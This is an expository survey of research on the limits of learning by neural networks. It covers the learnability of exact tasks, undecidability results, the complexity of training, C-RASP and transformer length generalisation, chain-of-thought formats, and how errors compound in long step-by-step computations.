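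A logical formula is satisfiable if some choice of true and false for its variables makes it true. Writing down a random formula is easy, but labelling it as satisfiable or unsatisfiable may take exponential time. An efficient generator of labelled examples therefore has to build each formula in a way that fixes its label in advance. If it outputs a formula labelled "unsatisfiable", the random bits it used are a short proof of the label, because anyone can rerun the generator with those bits and get the same formula and label. If the generator could produce every unsatisfiable formula, they would all have short proofs, and NP would equal coNP.

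Yehuda and colleagues also trained a recurrent network to decide whether the results of one database query are always among the results of another. A theorem prover labelled a small set of query pairs, and random rewrites that preserved the label turned each pair into a hundred. After 15 million examples, the network was right on 94.2 per cent of new pairs made the same way. Its accuracy was lower on all 537 million pairs of a certain small size, where always answering no would have scored above 90 per cent. It was lower still on a balanced set of longer queries.

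The experiment illustrates the danger of testing a network on data from the same generator as its training data, but it is weak evidence for the theorem, because the theorem concerns inputs of growing length and an ordinary change in the distribution of queries could explain the drop. Yehuda and colleagues point out that their result does not limit what networks can learn from correctly labelled data and does not apply to methods that need no labels, such as reinforcement learning.

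Examples for factoring are easy to generate, because multiplying two random primes gives a semiprime together with its factors, and every semiprime can arise this way. The theorem does not apply to factoring, which is not known to be NP-hard. The question of whether a number has a factor in a given range is in both NP and coNP, because the complete factorisation proves either answer. For instance, 8051 = 83 × 97 proves that 8051 has no factor between 2 and 50. The "easier part" in the theorem is also in both classes, so it may still be very hard. Experiments are needed to find out what networks learn from an unlimited supply of factoring examples.

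### Learning with unlimited time

Some limits on learning remain even with unlimited time. In 1967 E. Mark Gold studied learners that receive examples one at a time and may revise their guess after each one. Such a learner identifies a function in the limit if its guesses eventually settle on one correct program, even if it cannot detect when this has happened. As Papazov and colleagues recount, Gold proved that no algorithm can identify every computable function this way, even if it chooses the inputs.

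An adversary who knows the learner can construct a function that it fails to learn. The adversary first gives only zeros. The function that is always 0 is computable, so the learner must eventually guess a program whose next value is 0. The adversary then makes the next value 1 and returns to zeros until the learner again predicts a 0. Repeating this forever makes the learner guess wrong infinitely often. The function is computable because finding each value only requires running the learner and the programs it guesses.

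Learning becomes possible if the functions have a known time limit. The learner can then list all programs that stop within the limit and always guess the first one that agrees with the examples so far. The examples eventually rule out every wrong program listed before the correct one. Without a time limit this method fails, because the learner can't tell whether a candidate program will ever stop. Papazov and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning Algorithms in the Limit*, prove that a learner can also identify every computable function if it is given approximate running times or records of a machine's actions.

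Gold's theorem does not rule out learning for transformers of a given design, because a forward pass always halts and a learner could try every setting of the weights in turn. The search would take far too long, since even a network with 1,000 16-bit weights has 2^16,000 settings. Giving the learner records of a machine's actions does not guarantee a short search either. Papazov and Flammarion show that no method can learn every linear-time function from polynomially many such records of polynomial length.

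Gold's paper is better known in linguistics, for a theorem about learning a language only from examples of correct sentences. Many people have taken the theorem as a mathematical version of an argument that children are born with knowledge of grammar, though Johnson (2004) notes that views differ about what exactly it shows.

### When learnability itself is undecidable

The standard axioms of set theory, known as ZFC, neither prove nor disprove that a learner exists for one particular problem. Shai Ben-David and colleagues discovered this while studying a task they call estimating the maximum. The learner receives random points between 0 and 1 from an unknown distribution concentrated on a countable set, whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. It must name a finite set of points that captures nearly all the probability.

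This would be easy with whole numbers, because the learner could name every number up to the largest in its sample. The points between 0 and 1 cannot be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A more elaborate ordering works if the infinity of real numbers is small enough compared with other infinities, but ZFC does not determine its size.

The result has little bearing on practice. *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms* (2017), an early version of the work, acknowledges that such a case may not arise in applications. The theorem allows the learner to be any mathematical function, including one that no computer could run. Taylor (2019), in *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*, prefers to call the question "independent" and to reserve "undecidable" for questions that no algorithm can answer.

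*From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021) proves that no algorithm can decide, from a description of a class of yes-or-no functions, whether the class is learnable. Any program can be used to define such a class, which contains, for each step t that the program runs, every function that answers no for all whole numbers above t. If the program halts, the class is finite, and a finite number of examples is enough to learn it. If the program runs forever, the functions can vary freely on any finite number of inputs, and no number of examples is enough for every distribution. An algorithm that decided learnability would therefore also decide whether programs halt, which is impossible.

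*On characterizations of learnability with computable learners* (2022) shows that such cases are not isolated. It gives a general method for building families of classes, and in every family built this way, the question of which classes are learnable is either trivial or undecidable. These results are an obstacle to a universal test for learnability, but they don't prevent a proof that a particular class is learnable.

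If there is no time limit, classical PAC learning theory allows the learner to be any function from samples to rules. Computable PAC learning also requires the learner to be an algorithm. The 2021 undecidability result holds under this stricter definition too, provided that some function in the class fits the data perfectly.

### Networks that exist but cannot be constructed

Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen proved in 2022 that accurate networks can exist even when no algorithm can construct them from the training data. They studied problems such as reconstructing an image from a scanner's measurements. For every whole number K greater than 2, they found families of problems for which accurate networks exist, but no training algorithm obtains K correct digits with probability above one half. An algorithm can obtain K − 1 digits but may need arbitrarily many training examples,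 while a limited number is enough for K − 2 digits.

The difficulty arises because the data are real numbers, which a computer can read only to finitely many digits. For example, consider the task of finding u and v that minimise |u| + |v| subject to u + (1 + s)v = 1. If s is slightly below zero, the answer is u = 1 and v = 0. If s is slightly above zero, u is 0 and v is almost 1. An algorithm that has read only zeros in the digits of s cannot tell which case applies, so any answer it gives is far from correct for some tiny s.

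In this example, the wrong answer still makes |u| + |v| almost as small as possible, so the algorithm fails only to locate the best solution. Exact tasks avoid this problem because their inputs are finite strings, which a computer can read in full. Doron-Arad (2025) points out in *On the Hardness of Training Deep Neural Networks Discretely* that if the weights must also come from a finite list, a computer can find the best ones by trying every combination. The remaining difficulty is the amount of computation this search requires.

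### The cost of finding the best weights

Complexity theorists treat training as a yes-or-no question: given a network's layout, a set of examples, a loss function and a threshold, do weights exist that bring the total loss down to the threshold? Several researchers proved in 1988 that this problem is NP-hard, in one case for a network with only three neurons. The difficulty depends on which values the weights can take and the function each neuron computes. A ReLU neuron, the common type in the table below, replaces negative values with zero.

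| Permitted weights | Network | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Any real numbers | ReLU, one hidden layer | ∃R-complete |
| Fractions with polynomially many bits | ReLU, any depth | NP-complete |
| Fractions with polynomially many bits | Neurons that apply a polynomial such as x², deep | #P-hard |
| Numbers from a finite list | Neurons that only add, one hidden layer, one training example | NP-hard |

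A problem is ∃R-complete if it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Researchers believe such problems are harder than any problem in NP, partly because a solution may have no short description. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP.

The second and third rows come from *Why ReLU?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026). Squaring a number roughly doubles its length in bits, so a chain of 50 squarings can turn a short number into one with more than 10^15 bits. Neurons that square their inputs can also be combined to multiply, since xy = ½((x + y)² − x² − y²), so a deep network of them can encode almost any long calculation. In such a network, even deciding whether one weight's gradient is positive is probably intractable. ReLU neurons lengthen numbers much more slowly, so a computer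 can calculate exact gradients and check a proposed set of weights in polynomial time.

Doron-Arad and Mossel suggest that this difference may help explain the popularity of ReLU. But they also show that evaluating the network and its gradients is efficient for other neurons too when every result is rounded to a fixed number of bits, as it is on real hardware. The #P-hardness proof also uses an artificial loss function that reads out a single bit of an enormous number.

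Doron-Arad proved, assuming the exponential-time hypothesis, that the time needed to train certain two-layer networks grows steeply with their width. That hypothesis has been refuted, so this newer lower bound no longer follows. The NP-hardness results are unaffected because they assume only P ≠ NP.

### What these theorems leave open about ordinary tasks

NP-hardness means that, if P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm finds the best weights for every network layout and every set of examples. The proofs construct special cases in which fitting the examples with barely enough neurons requires solving a problem encoded in them. In practice, developers can use a much larger network. Doron-Arad notes that a suitable network with real-valued weights and more neurons than examples can always fit the examples perfectly. Developers also seldom need the lowest possible loss.

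The RSA argument is stronger in one respect, because RSA is useful only if nearly every randomly chosen key is hard to break. The difficulty is therefore typical of the class rather than confined to a few special cases. But RSA's designers built it to hide the rule from anyone who sees only examples, and there is no reason to expect the rules of addition or sorting to be similarly hard to learn from examples.

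All these learning theorems concern classes of functions. They cannot show that a single function is unlearnable, because a learner that ignores its data and always outputs a program for addition counts as having learned addition. Similarly, if an efficient factoring algorithm exists, some learner can always output it. If none exists, no learner can produce one, but the obstacle is then the difficulty of computing the factors rather than of learning to do so.

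### Exact learning as a research goal

György and colleagues argue that training for deductive reasoning should explicitly aim for correctness on every input. Developers of general-purpose systems do not know which inputs users will supply, so they must prepare for all of them. The usual practice is to find a benchmark on which the model does badly, add similar data and retrain. György and colleagues see this practice as a symptom of aiming for average performance when the goal is exactness.

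The rule "the first number is at least as large as the second" becomes "the first number is strictly larger" if the two numbers are swapped and every label is flipped. An ordinary feedforward network with random starting weights treats all input positions alike and both labels alike, so it favours neither rule. György and colleagues prove that a learner with no built-in preference between the two needs exponentially many random examples to learn either one reliably, and they report a similar result for transformers.

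Choosing the examples well can greatly reduce the number needed. One standard learning method, which places the boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side, needs at most 2n + 2 well-chosen examples to learn a rule that a single neuron can represent on n bits. Learning to compare two 50-bit numbers would take at most 202 such examples, compared with more than 500 trillion random ones. But someone who already knows the rule has to choose the examples, and a larger network would probably learn badly from the same set. Even with good examples, gradient descent approached the correct weights very slowly in simulations.

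A transformer trained on written reasoning to solve logic puzzles step by step did far better than one trained on answers alone, but it was still not exact. It scored 1.0 on puzzles like those in its training data and 0.999 on puzzles from a different generator.

One of several objections that György and colleagues discuss is that existing methods keep improving and may eventually make no mistakes that matter, without a change of goal. They accept that this is possible, but reply that even rare errors are unacceptable where a mistake could be catastrophic. That is a good reason to want exactness, but it does not show that the exactness has to come from a learned component.

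Another objection is that a symbolic program can do the exact computation, with learning used only to guide its search. A bad guess then wastes time but cannot produce a wrong answer. György and colleagues agree that this works when the input is already in symbolic form. For problems in ordinary language, a learned system first has to translate them into that form, and the translation may be wrong. In one study they cite, such a system correctly translated 76 per cent of familiar statements and 46 per cent of unfamiliar ones.

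Nobody can easily check whether a network has learned a task exactly, which is the hardest objection to answer. Testing every pair of 50-bit numbers would take 2^100 trials, or about 10^30. György and colleagues hope for formal verification methods, and argue that exact learning is worth pursuing even where it is difficult to check.

Proofs of exactness exist for some small or idealised networks. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) proves that certain networks can learn graph algorithms exactly, but the theorem assumes infinitely wide layers and limits the number of neighbours each vertex may have. Papazov and colleagues trained small networks to work on a grid of symbols, converted them into finite tables of rules, and proved that the tables correctly add, multiply and simulate any Turing machine on inputs of every length. The proofs extend to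 the networks themselves only under further assumptions about numerical stability, which Papazov and colleagues support with tests.

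## From short training examples to longer inputs

Length generalisation is the ability to stay correct on inputs longer than any seen in training. A network that gives the right parity for every string of up to 30 bits can still be wrong at 31. Infinitely many rules agree with parity on strings of up to 30 bits, including one that answers 'even' for anything longer. All these rules fit the training examples equally well, so which one a trained network follows depends on the training procedure.

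Some failures on longer inputs occur because the network has had no training on the later positions. If a network learns a separate vector for each position, training on 30-bit strings leaves the vector for position 31 at its random starting value. A common remedy is to start each training example at a random position in a longer window, so that every vector gets some training. However, this doesn't determine which rule the network learns. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) states that even in favourable experiments, networks may extend a task from 40 tokens to 500 but get worse at long enough lengths.

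### Programs that count

*Understanding Length Generalization by Thinking Like Transformers* (2023) reported that when transformers extended a task to longer inputs, a short program could solve that task in RASP, a language designed to mimic transformers. C-RASP is a simpler, exactly defined relative of RASP whose programs can be compiled into transformers.

A C-RASP program computes a value for every position of a string. As Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, it can test which symbol is at a position, combine yes-or-no values, and count the positions so far that have some property. It can also add, subtract and compare counts. The last line of the program, evaluated at the last position, gives the answer. The following program decides whether brackets are balanced:

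1. *opens* = the number of "(" so far
2. *closes* = the number of ")" so far
3. *bad* = *closes* is greater than *opens*
4. *failures* = the number of positions so far where *bad* is true
5. *accept* = *failures* is 0 and *opens* equals *closes*

The string "())(" has two brackets of each kind, but the program rejects it because the third symbol closes a bracket that was never opened:

| | ( | ) | ) | ( |
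|---|---|---|---|---|
| *opens* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| *closes* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| *bad* | no | no | yes | no |
| *failures* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *accept* | no | yes | no | no |

A transformer can run this program with attention that gives equal weight to all positions so far. At position i, this produces *opens*/i and *closes*/i, and comparing these fractions is the same as comparing the counts. Line 4 counts something that depends on other counts, so the program has depth two and needs two layers. The construction does not depend on the length of the string.

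Some simple tasks, including parity and the flip-flop task, have no C-RASP program. The flip-flop task is to decide whether the last symbol other than e in a string of a's, b's and e's is a b. Roughly speaking, counts show how often each symbol has occurred but not which came last. Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, note that in experiments transformers also fail to generalise to longer inputs on both tasks.

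### A learner that prefers simple transformers

In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this pattern for an idealised learner. For each n, the learner receives the correct output for every input of up to n/2 tokens. From all transformers that accept up to n tokens and reproduce those outputs, it picks one whose complexity is within 1/n of the minimum. Complexity is the sum of the numbers of layers and attention heads, the bits of precision, the sizes of the weights and a penalty for position-based attention to distant tokens. The transformers may use only relative positions, so shifting the whole input changes nothing.

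If a C-RASP program solves the task, then once n is large enough, the learner's transformer is correct on all inputs of up to n tokens, twice the length it was trained on. (The exact condition is slightly broader and also allows some use of positions.) The program guarantees a solution whose complexity stays the same at every length, so the learner never has to pick a much more complex one. Only finitely many different algorithms have a complexity below any fixed bound. Each wrong algorithm fails on some input, and once n/2 exceeds the lengths of these inputs, training rules them all out. The proof also works for training lengths other than n/2, as long as they keep growing as n does.

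Unlike this learner, ordinary training uses only a sample of the inputs, and gradient descent doesn't search for the simplest solution. Ordinary training also has no penalty for attention to distant positions, although Huang and colleagues argue that the usual random starting weights have a similar effect. The theorem gives no indication of how large n has to be.

### Chains of thought that extend to longer inputs

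A chain of thought makes transformers Turing complete, but Kraus and colleagues proved in April 2026 that training on worked steps does not remove these limits if the learner must also extend the chains to longer inputs. With a finite alphabet and standard position encodings, every yes-or-no task whose chain a C-RASP program can generate is in TC0, however long the chain is.

The proof uses two people, Alice and Bob. Alice has the input, and Bob has to write the chain of thought without seeing it. The program uses the input only through counts and a few symbols near the input's end, so Bob can write the chain once Alice sends him the program's counts at the last few positions. A count over n tokens takes about log n bits, so if Alice sends ten counts, there are only about n¹⁰ possible messages, each of which determines Bob's final answer. A threshold circuit can therefore compute the counts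 in constant depth and look up the answer in a table of polynomial size, without computing the chain.

The proof does not limit the work needed to fill in the table, so the theorem places these tasks in non-uniform TC0, where each input length may have its own circuit. Kraus and colleagues extend the argument from C-RASP to everything the idealised learner can learn with a guarantee. If non-uniform TC0 does not contain all of NC1, the learner has no reliable chain for evaluating Boolean formulas or composing permutations of five objects. On any such task, it fails at infinitely many training lengths if the test lengths grow fast enough relative to the training lengths. The theorem does not give the required growth rate, so it does not rule out success at twice the training length.

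Wei (2026) applies the theorem to language in *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization*. Sentences built from "both … and", "either … or" and "it is not the case that" can encode any Boolean formula, so deciding whether they are true is as hard as evaluating formulas. Wei concludes that transformers cannot learn to interpret sentences with unlimited nesting. That conclusion depends as much on the finite alphabet and the idealised learner as on the transformer.

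The format of a chain matters even for tasks in TC0. An obvious chain for parity records the running parity after each input bit, which requires finding the next bit at every step. Kraus and colleagues give a C-RASP program that avoids this search. It alternates between writing E (even) and O (odd) until it has written one more letter than there are ones in the input. For 1101, which has three ones, it writes E O E O, and the last letter is the answer. Each step needs only two counts and the previous letter.

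### Marker tokens and a log of changes

Merrill and Sabharwal simulated Turing machines with chains that require the network to go to a particular cell of the tape and find the latest record for that cell. C-RASP lacks both operations, the second of which is a form of the flip-flop problem. Kraus and colleagues avoid both by changing what the chain records.

They give every cell its own marker token, called a signpost. The input 1011 becomes 1 c₁ 0 c₂ 1 c₃ 1 c₄, and the chain refers to a cell by its marker. Longer inputs need more markers, so the alphabet is no longer finite. Sarrof and colleagues had already developed an extension called C\*-RASP for such cases. A C\*-RASP program can test whether two markers are the same, or whether one comes just before or after the other, but it cannot contain a rule for a particular marker. Its rules therefore work equally well for markers with higher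 numbers. During training, the markers in each example start from a random number, so the network practises with all the markers that longer inputs will need.

The chain also logs a write only if it changes the cell's contents, and it records both the old symbol and the new one. The network can then find the cell's current symbol by counting log entries, regardless of their order. For each symbol, it counts the changes to that symbol, subtracts the changes away from it, and adds one if the cell started with it. The result is 1 for the current symbol and 0 for all others. For example, if a cell starts with 0 and its log contains 0→1, 1→0, 0→1, two changes lead to 1 and one leads away from it, so the cell now holds 1.

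Sarrof and colleagues found the same distinction when they studied which plans a transformer can learn to check. In one of their examples, actions add balls of a given colour to a bag or remove them. If a plan may add red only when the bag has no red, and remove it only when the bag has some, counting additions and removals shows whether the bag contains red. If plans may include actions that change nothing, the answer depends on whether red was last added or removed, and the task contains the flip-flop problem.

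With markers and a log of changes, a C\*-RASP program can write a chain that simulates any Turing machine. For a machine with k tapes that takes t steps on an input of length n, the chain's length is O(k(n + t)). A version of the idealised learner for growing alphabets can therefore learn every computable function from such chains, however fast the test lengths grow relative to the training lengths. This does not contradict Gold's theorem, which concerns learners given only a function's values, because the chains record a machine's actions.

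Kraus and colleagues tested the two ideas on transformers with 25 million parameters, training them on inputs up to length 30 and testing them up to length 60. On parity, networks with the alternating format remained reliable at twice the training length, while networks with an ordinary chain failed. Markers clearly helped with Boolean formulas. On permutations of five objects, networks with markers generalised to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding the log of changes improved this further. These results somewhat overstate typical performance, because they come from the best three runs for each format, and the validation set used to select those runs included inputs longer than the training examples.

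The formats also helped three older open-weight language models (from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families) without further training. The models generally did better on formulas and permutations, especially longer ones, when the worked examples used numbers as markers. In another test, the models had to give the final values of variables in a piece of code without writing any steps. They did much better when a comment after each assignment gave the old and new values. A real model has a maximum context length, so a finite set of markers is enough in practice. It is less clear how to write a log of changes for problems with no obvious Turing machine.

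### How long the training examples must be

Yang and colleagues proved in March 2026 that no algorithm can calculate how long the training examples need to be for full C-RASP. The required length is a number N such that any two programs of at most c symbols that solve different tasks give different answers on some string of at most N symbols. If a learner knew that the correct program had at most c symbols and could calculate N, it could discard every wrong program after seeing the answers for all strings up to length N, and then stop.

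A way of calculating N would also reveal whether a given program accepts any string at all, since one could compare it with a program that accepts nothing on all strings up to length N. Yang and colleagues show that this is impossible because C-RASP programs can check solutions to equations. The equation x × y = z, for example, corresponds to strings such as

xxx zzzyZZZY zzzyZZZY

which encodes 3 × 2 = 6. The program checks that at every y, the number of z's exceeds the number of Z's by the number of x's, and that at every Y the two are equal. Each block then has as many z's as there are x's, and there is one block for each y, so the total number of z's is the product. By joining such strings together, a program can accept exactly the solutions of any system of polynomial equations in whole numbers. Deciding whether such a system has a solution is Hilbert's tenth problem, which no algorithm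 can solve.

The result holds even for programs of depth two, and so for two-layer transformers that round numbers everywhere except inside attention. The required length of the training examples grows faster than any computable function of the program's size. But this is the worst case, and a particular task such as matching brackets may need only short examples. The idealised learner still succeeds eventually, though there is no general way to determine when it has seen enough examples.

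Bounds on the required length exist for simpler cases. Chen and colleagues found them in 2025 for programs of depth one and some of depth two, and *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, by Izzo, Nichani and Lee, gives them for certain transformers with one or two layers. Yang and colleagues add a bound for a version of C-RASP that compares counts only with fixed numbers, not with each other. This version corresponds to transformers that use fixed precision throughout, including inside attention. The required length is at most exponential in the size of the program, and some programs need exponential length. For example, the number in the program "accept exactly 1,000,000 a's" takes 20 bits to write, but telling this program apart from one that accepts nothing requires a string of a million a's.

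Training on every string up to an exponential length takes a doubly exponential number of examples. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to a single exponential. The paper proves that if two programs in this version differ, they differ on a string with a short description, such as "a repeated 1,000,000 times, then b". The training data therefore needs to include only strings with short descriptions.

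This bound may explain an apparent counterexample to the theory. C-RASP can express parity for strings with at most k ones, for any fixed k, so transformers should generalise to longer strings on this task, but in experiments they fail even at k = 50. The known program handles each possible number of ones separately, so its size grows with k, and the bound on the number of training examples is exponential in k. A program for "more than k ones" only has to store k, which takes about log k bits, so the bound is polynomial in k. In experiments by Zetzsche and colleagues, transformers generalised to longer strings much better on tasks of this second kind. However, both bounds are upper limits, so they do not prove that parity with at most k ones needs so many examples.

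With limited training data, longer examples can be better than more examples. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) studies fixed-precision transformers and a learner that tries random weights until it fits the data. Two such transformers that agree on every string up to some length C agree on all strings, because a machine that passes through at most C stages and never returns to an earlier one can track the difference between them. A random string is informative if it takes the machine to its final stage. At each stage, at least one of the s letters in the alphabet moves the machine forward, so the share of informative strings of length K is at least the probability of getting C or more successes in K trials with success rate 1/s.

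With two letters and C = 15, that probability is about 1 in 33,000 for strings of length 15, but 57 per cent for strings of length 30. Doubling the length therefore reduces the number of examples that the theorem requires by a factor of about 19,000. Beyond length 30, extra length helps little, and adding examples helps more. In their experiments on one formal language, longer training strings also gave better results than more short strings with the same total number of tokens. The general formula for C gives enormous values for networks of practical size, so the theorem is more useful for understanding this trade-off than for calculating how much data a network needs.

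### Allowing a little retraining

A network might learn the right procedure and still need small adjustments as inputs grow. For example, attention spreads more thinly over a longer input, which can blur a correct rule. Davidovich and Ringel (2026), in *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, propose a definition that allows for this. A transformer "captures" a task if, for every small error rate δ, the following procedure works:

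1. Train the network on some fixed number of examples of size up to T₀.
2. For any larger size T, train it further on at most C₀ log(T/T₀) new examples, where C₀ may depend on δ but not on T.
3. The network must then be right on more than a share 1 − δ of random inputs of size T.

Davidovich and Ringel chose a budget of examples that grows logarithmically with input size, so going from size 100 to 200 allows as many new examples as going from 1,000 to 2,000. They did so because a larger budget could let the network learn the task afresh at each size. Capture is a weaker requirement than exactness, since it allows errors at every size and sets no standard for rare inputs.

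In their experiments, transformers appeared to capture sorting, a simple form of retrieval and, on average, finding a three-token string. They did not capture shortest paths, maximum flow through a network or parsing with a grammar. Davidovich and Ringel also prove that infinitely wide transformers cannot capture tasks that take much more than T³ steps even for a method allowed to fail on a small share of inputs. Under a further assumption about wide networks, the limit falls to about T². That limit is consistent with the failure on parsing, but shortest paths and maximum flow are within it, so the failures on those two tasks must have another cause.

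### Seven theories and trained networks

In October 2026, Altabaa and colleagues published the broadest test of such theories so far. They worked out what seven theories predict for 19 kinds of task and trained small transformers on each. In one experiment, they tested whether a four-layer network could learn a task at sizes from 8 to 256. In another, they trained networks on sizes up to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256, using 27 combinations of network size and position encoding, with five runs of each. They counted a task as easy if at least one run scored 90 or more on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect accuracy, so a task could count as easy even if no network solved it exactly.

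The table shows how many predictions were right. Star-free languages are regular languages that can be recognised without counting modulo a number, and they correspond to transformers in which each head reads a single earlier position. The sensitivity theory applies only to some of the tasks.

| Theory | Learning a task | Extending it to longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 |
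| Star-free languages | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 |
| AC0 | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 |
| Limited information flow | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 |
| TC0 | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 |
| Message passing in rounds | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 |
| Sensitivity | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 |

Of the predictions about learning, 34 of the 40 "hard" ones were right, compared with 47 of the 83 "easy" ones. Part of this gap reflects the choice of tasks, since the networks failed to learn 11 of the 19. Predicting "hard" every time would have been right 11 times, more often than the predictions based on TC0, which is only an upper bound.

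C-RASP, AC0 and the star-free theory correctly predict the networks' failure on parity, but they wrongly attribute it to limited expressive power. With 65,536 training strings of eight bits, the networks reached only 49.7 to 59.1 per cent accuracy on the training data itself. Only 256 different strings of eight bits exist, few enough for a network of this size to store every answer, so the obstacle must lie in training. Hahn and Rofin got transformers to learn parity at such lengths, which suggests that the details of training matter too.

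C-RASP underestimates what trained networks can do on some retrieval tasks. In one task, the network receives a list and a position and must return the item at that position. C-RASP predicts that this is hard when the list can grow, because its equal-weight attention cannot pick out an item that the input specifies. The trained networks learned the task at every size. They also learned to find the previous occurrence of the current symbol and return the symbol after it, and 5 of the 27 combinations extended this to longer inputs. Altabaa and colleagues prove that, for one retrieval task with m-bit keys, a C-RASP program needs a size of at least about 2^m/m, while a single ordinary attention head needs a width only proportional to m.

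C-RASP's prediction was also too optimistic for brackets nested at most four deep. Networks learned this task at every size up to 256 when they trained at that size, but none that trained on short inputs succeeded at 256. For a single type of bracket with unlimited nesting, one run did extend to 256, in a network without position encodings. The encoding that worked best for retrieval by position was different from the one that worked best for finding the previous occurrence. None of the seven theories explains these differences, although Huang and colleagues link some encodings to different versions of C-RASP.

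With reasoning switched off, the five large language models that Altabaa and colleagues tested were reliable up to size 128 only at checking whether all the bits in a list are ones and whether a graph contains a given edge. They failed at majority and at retrieval by position on longer lists, both of which the small transformers had learned. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, solved most of the tasks up to size 128, though not binary addition.

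## Errors in long step-by-step computations

A language model can follow the right procedure and still get a long calculation wrong, because a single error at any step can change the final answer. The length of calculation it can complete correctly depends on how often it makes errors and on what happens after an error.

### Independent errors

The simplest model assumes that every step is right with the same probability p, that errors at different steps are independent, and that nothing repairs an error. The chance that t steps are all right is then p^t. Setting this equal to a target success rate s and taking logarithms gives

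$$t=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

If each step is 99.9 per cent accurate (p = 0.999), the chance of an error-free run falls below one half (s = 0.5) at 693 steps, since t = 0.6931/0.0010005 = 692.8. At 99 per cent accuracy this happens at 69 steps, and at 99.99 per cent at about 6,900. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that a small gain in single-step accuracy can greatly increase the length of task a model can finish.

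The Tower of Hanoi is the usual test case. A stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest disk at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length and squares the chance of an error-free run. With an error rate of 0.5 per cent per move, the model predicts:

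| Disks | Moves | Chance of an error-free run |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% |
| 6 | 63 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% |
| 9 | 511 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% |

Accuracy collapses between six and ten disks, although no single move has become harder.

### Errors that are not independent

Some errors are repairable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or failed beyond repair. Suppose that at each step a clean run has a 1 per cent chance of becoming contaminated, while a contaminated run has a 9 per cent chance of recovering and a 1 per cent chance of failing. One error in ten is then fatal, and the run has an even chance of lasting more than 700 steps, compared with 69 if every error were fatal.

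Recovering from a mistake usually requires finding it, which models do badly. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested whether six models could find the step where an AI agent's run had gone wrong. On software tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 picked the exact step in 21.9 per cent of cases and came within three steps in 48.7 per cent.

Error rates also differ between kinds of step. *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) located the first error in 24,000 written searches. Models went wrong about 0.3 per cent of the time when registering a new state, but only 0.01 per cent when expanding one. An average error rate over both kinds of step doesn't match the rate for either, and it changes if longer problems contain a different mix of steps.

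Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that the independent model fitted their data poorly. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight repetitive tasks, using about 200,000 prompts. Their alternative starts from small errors in attention, which push the network's final vector away from its correct value. The output token changes only when the total push exceeds a threshold. If the errors share a cause, they add up rather than cancel, so the typical push grows in proportion to the task's length c. When the push can point in two independent directions, with normally distributed sizes, the accuracy is

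$$a=1-e^{-1/(rc^2)},$$

where r measures the noise. The general formula has a second adjustable parameter for the number of directions. The next table compares the two models when both predict 50 per cent accuracy at 100 steps.

| Steps | Independent errors | Accumulating noise |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.7% |

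When noise accumulates, accuracy stays almost perfect for longer and then drops faster, so the decline looks even more like a sudden loss of ability. The formula matched most of the results, but this does not establish the mechanism, because a version with uncorrelated errors fitted about as well, although it needed more error directions.

The error rate may also rise during a run. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) report that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, solved 78 per cent of permutation puzzles that needed 10 steps and 34 per cent of those that needed 30. An error rate that starts near 2 per cent and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step reproduces both figures. At that rate, the model would solve half of the puzzles that needed 22 steps. With a constant error rate of 2 per cent, it would not fall to half until 35 steps. Guo and colleagues attribute the decline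 to attention, which they argue tracks the state less accurately as the text grows. But the model also had to find the moves in these puzzles, so each step may have been harder in the longer ones.

### Textbook algorithms and the Tower of Hanoi dispute

Early benchmarks tested whether networks could learn to execute standard algorithms. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (2022) contains 30 algorithms, which its designers chose from 94 algorithms and data structures in the well-known textbook CLRS, named for its authors' initials. For each algorithm, it records intermediate values that follow the textbook's pseudocode. The designers left out NP-hard problems because they wanted reliable correct answers for large inputs. *The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (2024) converted the records into text so that researchers could train and test language models on them.

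*The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, drew much wider attention to the subject. It tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, on puzzles of adjustable size, including the Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing and Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of pieces have to change places. Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Supplying the solution algorithm in the prompt hardly helped.

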